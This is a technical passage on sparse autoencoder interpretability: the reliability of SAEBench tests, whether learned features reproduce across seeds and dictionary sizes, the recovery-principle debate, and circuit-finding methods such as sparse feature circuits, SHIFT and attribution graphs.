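Random baselines show whether a test can distinguish a good SAE from a very bad one, but researchers who develop new SAEs usually need to compare two reasonably good ones. Chanin therefore examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. He measured how much their scores vary when nothing about the SAE changes, whether the scores improve as an SAE trains, and whether they agree with the known truth on artificial data.

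#### Noise from one run to the next

Running the same test twice on the same SAE gives slightly different scores, because the random seed affects things like which texts or latents the test samples. Chanin ran each test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. In the table, sae-probes is the newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of five. The last column gives the smallest difference in score between two SAEs that would be reliable if each were tested once.

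| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

TPP measures whether ablating the latents for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. Its minimum reliable difference is larger than its average score, so a single comparison on this version of the test is nearly worthless.

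To see where the minimum comes from, take the original one-latent probing test. If a single score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. For 95% confidence, the difference must exceed this by a factor $t$. The factor would be 1.96 if $s$ were known exactly, but with an estimate from only five runs it is 2.776. The result is

$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s = 3.93 \times 0.009 \approx 0.035$$

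A published gap of 0.03 between two SAEs, each tested once, is therefore too small to establish that one is better. Averaging $S$ runs per SAE lowers the minimum to $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ also shrinks as $S$ increases. Three runs each reduce it to $2.27s$, or 0.020, and five runs to $1.46s$, or 0.013. (The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0 for these multiples, which don't follow from its own formula.) A gap of 0.03 would be reliable with three runs per SAE if this were the only source of noise.

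The noise also depends on the SAE. For the other three SAEs that Chanin tested, the standard deviation on one-latent probing was between 0.003 and 0.006, so the smallest meaningful gap between single runs is 0.012 to 0.024. A gap of 0.03 could be meaningful for those SAEs even without averaging.

Repeating the test on the same SAEs measures their scores more precisely but doesn't remove the luck involved in training. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, with different random seeds. On one-latent probing, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in the scores and the choice of variant for only 5%. A different variant scored highest with each seed.

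The frozen-decoder probing scores, 0.69 and 0.72, also differ by 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues measured a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the baseline. Under Chanin's formula, a difference must then be about 0.047 to be reliable, and a gap of 0.03 would need at least six seeds per SAE. The experiment is therefore too noisy to show either that the trained SAE is better on this test or that the two are the same.

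#### Scores that fall during training

A good measure of quality should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. Most scores improved, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when the test ablated 50 or more latents. SCR, which measures whether ablation can remove an unwanted correlation from a classifier, also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at the standard setting of ten latents. Someone who used these scores to decide when to stop training would stop early or not train at all.

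Sae-probes distinguished these four SAEs better than any other test except the reconstruction measures. The differences between SAEs were five to seven times as large as the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was only 1.8 for label scores and about 1 for the cause part of RAVEL. Reconstruction error had a ratio of 14, but the Matching Pursuit results show why researchers can't simply use it instead.

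The four Matryoshka variants were much harder to separate. Of 34 scores, only seven reliably reflected which variant was tested: four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one and five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. The tests also ranked the variants inconsistently, with an average correlation of 0.08 between rankings, compared with 0.44 for the four more varied SAEs. SAEBench can thus identify large differences, but noise mostly hides the effects of the small design changes that researchers often want to compare.

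#### Agreement with the truth

For the last part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* and adapted probing, TPP and SCR to that data. A probing task might be to determine whether feature 1,347 is active. Chanin then used a rank correlation to compare the SAEs' scores with how closely their directions matched the true features.

Probing scores agreed reasonably well with the ground truth. For single features that the SAEs were large enough to learn, the correlation was 0.70 when probes used one latent and 0.49 when they used 16. It was lower with 16 partly because nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, even though some SAEs' directions matched the true features much more closely than others'. For features too rare to fit in the dictionary, the correlation with one latent was close to zero, as it should be.

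TPP with ten latents had a correlation of −0.03 for features that the SAEs could learn and 0.42 for features that the SAEs were too small to learn. This suggests that TPP measures some kind of mixing between features.

SCR looked better with ten latents, where the correlation was 0.65. But when Chanin tested a perfect SAE, built from the true features, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs usually got worse scores. In three variants of the artificial data, the correlation at ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each of these figures comes from only five trained SAEs.

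Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR at all. This weakens some earlier conclusions, such as Karvonen and colleagues' finding that most kinds of SAE score worse on SCR as their dictionaries grow. The trend may be real, but SCR isn't reliable enough to establish it.

Chanin judges sae-probes the most reliable test and attributes this to its larger set of datasets and more careful probe fitting. But like other probing tests, it ignores the decoder, so shuffling an SAE's decoder directions would not lower the score. RAVEL does depend on the decoder, and its overall score was also among the least noisy. Nobody can yet check RAVEL or label scores against known answers in this way, because the artificial data contains no text to label and no language model to edit.

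## Whether the same features come back

Researchers can compare two SAEs even without a list of a language model's true features. If the features are properties of the network, an SAE trained from different random weights, with a different number of latents, or on a different sample of text should still recover them.

Two SAEs with the same objective can make the same mistake, such as merging features that always occur together, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the features are real. Disagreement is more informative, because at most one of two conflicting dictionaries can match the features the network uses.

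### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so researchers first have to work out which latent in one dictionary corresponds to which in the other. They usually match latents by the cosine similarity of their directions.

| | $b_1 = (0.71, 0.71, 0)$ | $b_2 = (0, 0.28, 0.96)$ | $b_3 = (0.6, -0.8, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0.71 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Sidewalk, $(0, 1, 0)$ | 0.71 | 0.28 | −0.80 |
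| French, $(0, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |

The simplest rule pairs each latent in A with its nearest neighbour in B. "Tree" and "sidewalk" then both go to $b_1$, and with the usual threshold of 0.7 all three latents have a match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs "sidewalk" with $b_1$, "French" with $b_2$ and "tree" with $b_3$. The last pair falls below the threshold, so only two of the three latents have a match.

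On real SAEs the two rules give almost the same results, and the threshold matters more. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance for random directions, but two directions with that similarity are still about 45 degrees apart. In the example, $b_1$ is an equal mixture of tree and sidewalk and counts as a match for either one.

### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama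 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The latent it was paired with in a second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the citation latent.

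The overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activations rather than the list of features the network uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and looked for each latent of one SAE in the other 95. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

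These proportions vary a lot between networks. The unstable share was 0.5% at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 47% in a large dictionary for Pythia 160M. More training doesn't remove the problem. In the GPT-2 setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

In GPT-2, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "Tro", while a typical stable one fired on the phrase "no longer". Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely they fire.

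Stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which label scores often fail to do. When the same team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many labels still scored well.

A more stable SAE isn't necessarily better. At a similar sparsity, 81% of the latents in a ReLU SAE were stable, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE, but the ReLU SAE explained only 83% of the variance, while the TopK SAE explained 89%.

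### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good descriptions of something real. Any point in a plane is a combination of two perpendicular directions, and rotating those directions gives another pair that works just as well. Two SAEs could therefore learn the same plane but different directions within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features random directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each learned direction in the plane came back in only about a quarter of runs.

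Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions each group of latents effectively occupies in GPT-2. The unstable group occupied about 65% of the 768 dimensions and the stable group about 81%. The main directions of the unstable group in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in another. This supports the idea of a shared region, but the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 500. That is very different from a plane in 32 dimensions, and a subspace of that size would capture about 65% of even a random vector's squared length. The artificial data shows that rotation can produce unstable latents, but the researchers accept that it may not explain all of them in real networks.

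They also pooled latents from several SAEs, removed duplicates, built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones and tuned it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

### Different amounts of data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained four kinds of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

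Most of the usual scores barely depended on the amount of data. Reconstruction came close to the reference early on, and label and RAVEL scores showed no clear trend. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the label score was 0.703 with 5 million activations and 0.712 with 500 million, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.657 to 0.641.

But the individual latents kept changing. The table shows how many latents in the Gemma 2 2B SAEs matched the reference under the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used.

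| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The experiment didn't include a second reference SAE with another seed, so the ceiling for these figures is unknown. If two reference SAEs with different seeds shared only 40% of their latents, 29% would be almost three quarters of the ceiling.

The runs may also have started from the same random weights, which would make the dictionaries look more reproducible than they are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. One of those pairs has a similarity below 0.2 and unrelated labels (the word "average" in one SAE and mathematical formatting in the other).

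The amount of training is also unclear. Ghosh and colleagues say they held the number of training steps fixed and used each activation once. These can't both be true with batches of 2,048, so part of the improvement may come from longer training rather than more varied data.

They also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that training approaches the best possible solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. More data doesn't guarantee either condition. If two dictionaries fit the activations equally well, training can produce either one, however much text is used.

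### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the latents in more systematic ways. One is splitting, where several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

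Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain why a sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to combine features into single latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. A penalty that counts active latents then falls by half, and an L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 if the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and both features have strength 1. An SAE with room for nine latents therefore has a lower penalty if it learns "blue square" as one latent than if it learns "blue" and "square" separately.

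Absorption is a less obvious version of the same problem, as in the earlier example of pigs and mammals. A "starts with S" latent can fail to fire on "short" because a separate latent for "short" also covers the first letter. If $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ is the rest of what the network represents about "short", the activation is $s + w$. Separate latents for $s$ and $w$ would both have to fire, but a "short" latent that points along $s + w$ can reconstruct the activation alone. The encoder can then keep the "starts with S" latent off by taking the dot product of the activation with $s - w$, which is zero for "short" but still positive for "sun".

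*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Letting more latents fire reduces absorption, but it also reduced the overlap between the features learned from different seeds. Absorption is therefore probably not the main reason that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features.

Hedging happens when a dictionary is too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features will mix correlated features together. They attribute this to the reconstruction loss, not the sparsity penalty. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "tree" but no room for "sidewalk", and half of the texts about trees also mention a sidewalk. Let the latent add $\beta$ units of the sidewalk direction whenever it fires. The average squared error on those texts is

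$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \beta)^2$$

which is 0.5 for a pure tree latent and falls to 0.25 at $\beta = 0.5$. The SAE does better by always guessing half a sidewalk. The number of active latents stays the same, so a penalty on that number can't prevent it.

Hedging gets worse in narrower SAEs and absorption gets worse in wider ones, so changing the width alone may reduce one problem while worsening the other. Matching at a similarity threshold of 0.7 can also miss both problems. For example, the hedged tree latent has a similarity of 0.89 with the true tree direction, so it would count as a match.

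### The argument against canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs could ever find canonical units, which they define as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

Inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If reconstruction improves, the inserted latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. In GPT-2, reconstruction usually improved when the latent's similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. When the second-smallest SAE was compared with the smallest, which has 768 latents, 657 of its 1,536 latents fell below this threshold, including one for "make sure".

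A "meta-SAE" was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a larger SAE to test whether latents are atomic. It described each direction as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The components of the latent for Albert Einstein included entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the labels of a latent's components picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The components also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

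The first result shows that small dictionaries miss features, which would also happen if the network had a fixed list of features longer than the dictionary. The second is a more serious challenge because it suggests that larger SAEs learn combinations instead of getting closer to basic features. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a good part of "Einstein" may not be a combination of simpler features. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

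### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues responded in October 2026 with a theory in which such units do exist and SAEs find them gradually. They call the units atoms, and assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ atoms and that no two such sums are equal. They prove that if the data also contains varied enough combinations of atoms, no exact description can use fewer active features than the atoms do. Any exact dictionary with fewer entries than there are atoms must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once.

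Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom. The recovery principle concerns which ones they find. Sort the atoms by how often they occur, and let $p_i$ be the frequency of atom $i$. An SAE with $m$ latents and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible will find atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

Here $T(m)$ is the total frequency of all atoms except the $m$ most common, and $C$ is an unknown constant. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the condition covers rarer atoms. The guarantee also requires the right number of active latents and data in which any two atoms sometimes occur apart.

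The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is about $1/m$, and even with $C = 1$, the guarantee covers only the 100 most common atoms for a dictionary of 10,000 latents. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
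3. A large enough SAE should find both broad features and the narrow ones within them.

The last prediction implies that a feature lost to splitting should eventually return. Suppose the true atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one latent for them learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on every pet. With three, it can learn each atom separately, and "pet" comes back.

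#### The tests

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, usually for search. The training data came from about 90 million texts. The number of active latents rose from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

For the first prediction, they looked for each latent in every larger SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. When they compared firing patterns instead of directions, the figures were 60% and 66%. In the larger SAEs, more common latents were more likely to persist.

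For the second, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched from one collection to another. Their baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. At most 15% of its directions matched. This baseline is easy to beat, because principal components depend directly on the variances in each collection. Some of the collections also overlap, which makes a match more likely.

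For the third, they looked for latents that identified the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. At every level of these hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. In the Gemini SAEs, the feature "starts with A" split and later returned. The table shows how often the best latent for this feature fired on words with four different beginnings.

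| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

This is the most striking evidence for the theory, but the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore result mainly from too few active latents rather than too small a dictionary.

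The example also shows a weakness in the test of the first prediction. In the middle dictionary, the "A" latent had stopped firing on most of the words, but its direction had hardly changed, so a comparison of directions would count it as the same latent throughout.

### Whether the evidence conflicts

The measurements differ less than the conclusions suggest. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with a different seed, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

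| Study | Network | Latents | What had to match | Latents found with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | Decoder | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | Decoder | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | Decoder | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
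| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

At 32,768 latents, the figure is 55%, or 42% under the stricter rule. As the Gemini SAEs grow, the share of reproducible latents falls, but their number rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Paulo and Belrose focus on the falling share and say that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. The recovery principle predicts the rising number and is compatible with the falling share, since larger dictionaries contain more rare latents that training may not find.

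Frequency only partly supports this reading. Unstable latents in GPT-2 fired less often on average, but Paulo and Belrose found a substantial number of orphans that fired more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs. The theory is also hard to refute with such numbers, because $C$ is unknown and "many" matches could mean almost any share.

Researchers disagree about the latents that don't come back. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right that some features crowd into a shared subspace, those features may violate the assumption that no two sparse sums give the same activation. For example, three directions in a plane violate it when two or more can be active at once. In that case, no dictionary size would make the individual latents reproducible, though the subspace could be.

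The other disagreement is over combinations like "Einstein". Peng and colleagues expect them to separate into atoms in a large enough SAE with enough active latents. Leask and colleagues grew the dictionary 128-fold but kept about 40 latents active in nearly all their GPT-2 SAEs, and the theory also predicts combinations in that setting. Neither study settles the question for language models, because the evidence that features return comes only from embedding models.

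A decisive experiment would train SAEs on the activations of one language model, with sizes from a few hundred to over a million latents and several levels of sparsity at each size. It would repeat the training with different seeds and separate data samples, then compare both directions and firing patterns, using a similarity threshold nearer 0.9 and grouping latents by how often they fire. If atoms exist, latents of a given frequency should become more reproducible as the dictionary grows, and "scientist" and "German" should replace combinations like "Einstein". If combinations keep increasing even when many latents can be active at once, Leask and colleagues are probably right. If individual latents stay unstable but the subspace they occupy recurs in every run, the subspace would be the better unit to study.

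## Subnetworks built from features

To produce "have" rather than "has" after a plural subject, a network has to detect the plural noun, carry that information past any words between the subject and the verb, and use it to favour one verb form. A latent that fires on plural nouns explains only the first step, so researchers look for a circuit of latents that together account for the behaviour. Some build circuits from SAE latents that contribute to it across many similar prompts. Others replace part of the network with transcoders and trace the computation on a single prompt.

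### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They used SAEs on the output of every attention and feedforward layer, and on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The nodes of each circuit are the latents and an error node for each SAE.

The procedure starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt), and a metric $m$ for the behaviour. Here the metric is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in the metric when researchers run the clean prompt but give that one node its value from the patch prompt:

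$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every node. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, by multiplying the change in each node's value by the slope of the metric at the clean value:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

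Attribution patching takes one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass for the slopes. It is inaccurate when the slope changes between the two values. Suppose a latent goes from 0 to 3, and the metric stays constant until the latent reaches 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the slope at ten points between the two values and multiplies it by the change in the latent. The slope is 1 at seven of these points and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate in most of the network but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients.

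They averaged the estimates over many pairs and kept every node whose effect, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold. They then estimated the effect of each connection between nodes in a similar way and applied a second threshold to get the edges.

### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the behaviour survived. If $m(M)$ is the metric for the full network and $m(\emptyset)$ is the metric with all nodes at their averages, then

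$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

The ideal is 1. For completeness, they left the rest of the network intact, ablated the circuit, and applied the same formula:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

The ideal here is 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit should be able to produce the behaviour.

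A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. Suppose a network has two latents that both signal a plural subject, and the metric is 4 with both, 3.6 with only one and 0 with neither. A circuit containing only the first latent leaves out half of the mechanism, but still has a high faithfulness of 3.6/4 = 0.9. The rest of the network still contains the second latent, so the completeness score is also 0.9, when it should be 0.

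The opposite can happen when the steps form a chain. If one latent detects the plural and a second uses it to promote "have", a circuit containing only the first latent has a perfect completeness score of 0, because removing that latent breaks the chain. The circuit's faithfulness is also 0, because the first latent can't produce the behaviour alone.

On subject–verb agreement, circuits built from latents needed about 100 nodes to explain most of the behaviour in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of it. Removing a few nodes from the latent-based circuits eliminated the behaviour. This shows that those nodes are necessary but, as in the chain example, not that they fully explain the behaviour.

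Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison with neurons is also somewhat unfair, because an error node is a vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. In the Pythia SAEs, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Leaving out the error nodes in the attention and feedforward layers did limited damage, but leaving out those in the residual stream severely disrupted the network. The scores also exclude the first third of each circuit, where latents respond to particular words that the test prompts might not contain.

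The circuits that people can read are much less faithful. Marks and colleagues examined sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", where the verb has to agree with "girls", not "teacher". They kept the circuits small enough to label, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, but each had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour. Both circuits had latents that detect the number of the main subject and latents that mark the end of the relative clause, where the network needs that information again, which is a plausible mechanism for agreement.

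Marks and colleagues also grouped text from a large corpus into thousands of narrow behaviours and computed a circuit for each. Some groups combined different mechanisms. For example, Pythia predicts "to" partly with a latent for words that can precede an infinitive, such as "allowed", and partly with another for objects of verbs, as in "direct the user to". Nobody chose these behaviours in advance, which is an advantage, but Marks and colleagues had no established way to evaluate the circuits. The method also takes a lot of compute for larger networks. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports significant difficulties with models larger than Gemma 2 2B.

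### SHIFT

If a circuit shows what a classifier relies on, a person can remove the parts it shouldn't rely on, a method Marks and colleagues call SHIFT. As in the earlier SCR example, they trained a linear classifier on each network's activations to tell male professors from female nurses, in this case from biographies. They computed a circuit for the classifier's accuracy, read the texts that activated each latent, and judged whether it was relevant to profession. They judged 55 of 67 latents irrelevant for Pythia and 43 of 46 for Gemma, and set these to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

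The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "worst group" is the lowest accuracy on any of these four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: all | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: all | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random latents removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
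| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no examples of male nurses or female professors. In Gemma, removing the latents also made the classifier worse at recognising professions, and retraining fixed this without restoring the reliance on gender.

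The LessWrong post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task was too easy to validate the method. In Pythia, ten of the 55 removed latents came from the SAE on the token embeddings. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group. Removing either set produces most of the gain in overall accuracy, but removing the token-embedding latents helps the worst group more.

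Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies worked about as well as SHIFT when the classifier used an earlier layer than the one Marks and colleagues chose. Trained on the edited text, that classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group. At the layer they chose, deletion gave 86.5%, slightly worse than SHIFT without retraining and clearly worse than SHIFT with it.

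A commenter who accepted the criticism pointed out that deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, while SHIFT can reveal an unwanted cue that nobody suspected. The commenter also worried that SHIFT may have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. The experiment can't rule that out, because its cue was well known and easy to find in single words.

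In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) ablated SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B to reduce demographic stereotypes. Ablating latents chosen by their estimated effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's ability to recognise demographics from names. For stereotypes about education, choosing latents by correlation worked better, so a large estimated effect isn't always the best guide to what to remove.

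### Replacement models and attribution graphs

The edges in a circuit of SAE latents are approximations, because the network's own feedforward layers still perform the computation between the nodes. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem by building circuits from transcoders.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method with cross-layer transcoders. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feedforward layer and all later ones. The rebuilt output of layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over the latents $a^{\ell'}$ of every layer up to that point:

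$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

They trained these transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing all of a model's feedforward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts for a much narrower task.

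A match of 50% is too low for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the normalisation factors from the original network, and hold them fixed. They also add back the transcoder's error at every layer as a constant. The local replacement model therefore matches the original exactly on that prompt however bad the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the latents are right.

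With attention fixed, the effect of one latent on another is linear. If a latent $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to a latent $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

A latent's score before the sparsity rule is applied is the sum of the edges into it. If a "Texas" latent has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a latent that promotes "Austin", the edge between them adds 3 to the "Austin" latent's score. The full attribution graph contains the prompt's tokens, every active latent, the error nodes, the possible outputs and all the edges between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

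To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edge weights and rescale each node's inputs to sum to 1. For each node, they multiply the edge weights along every path to the output and add up the products to get an influence score. They keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes. They also group similar latents by hand into "supernodes", because a single idea is often split among many latents. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve.

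Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. Graph completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from latents and tokens. Higher is better, unlike with the completeness score for circuits. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For a sentence about examiner interviews, graph completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, achieves about 0.95 and 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The simplified diagrams in the published case studies have no scores, because Ameisen and colleagues leave out parts they consider necessary but uninteresting.

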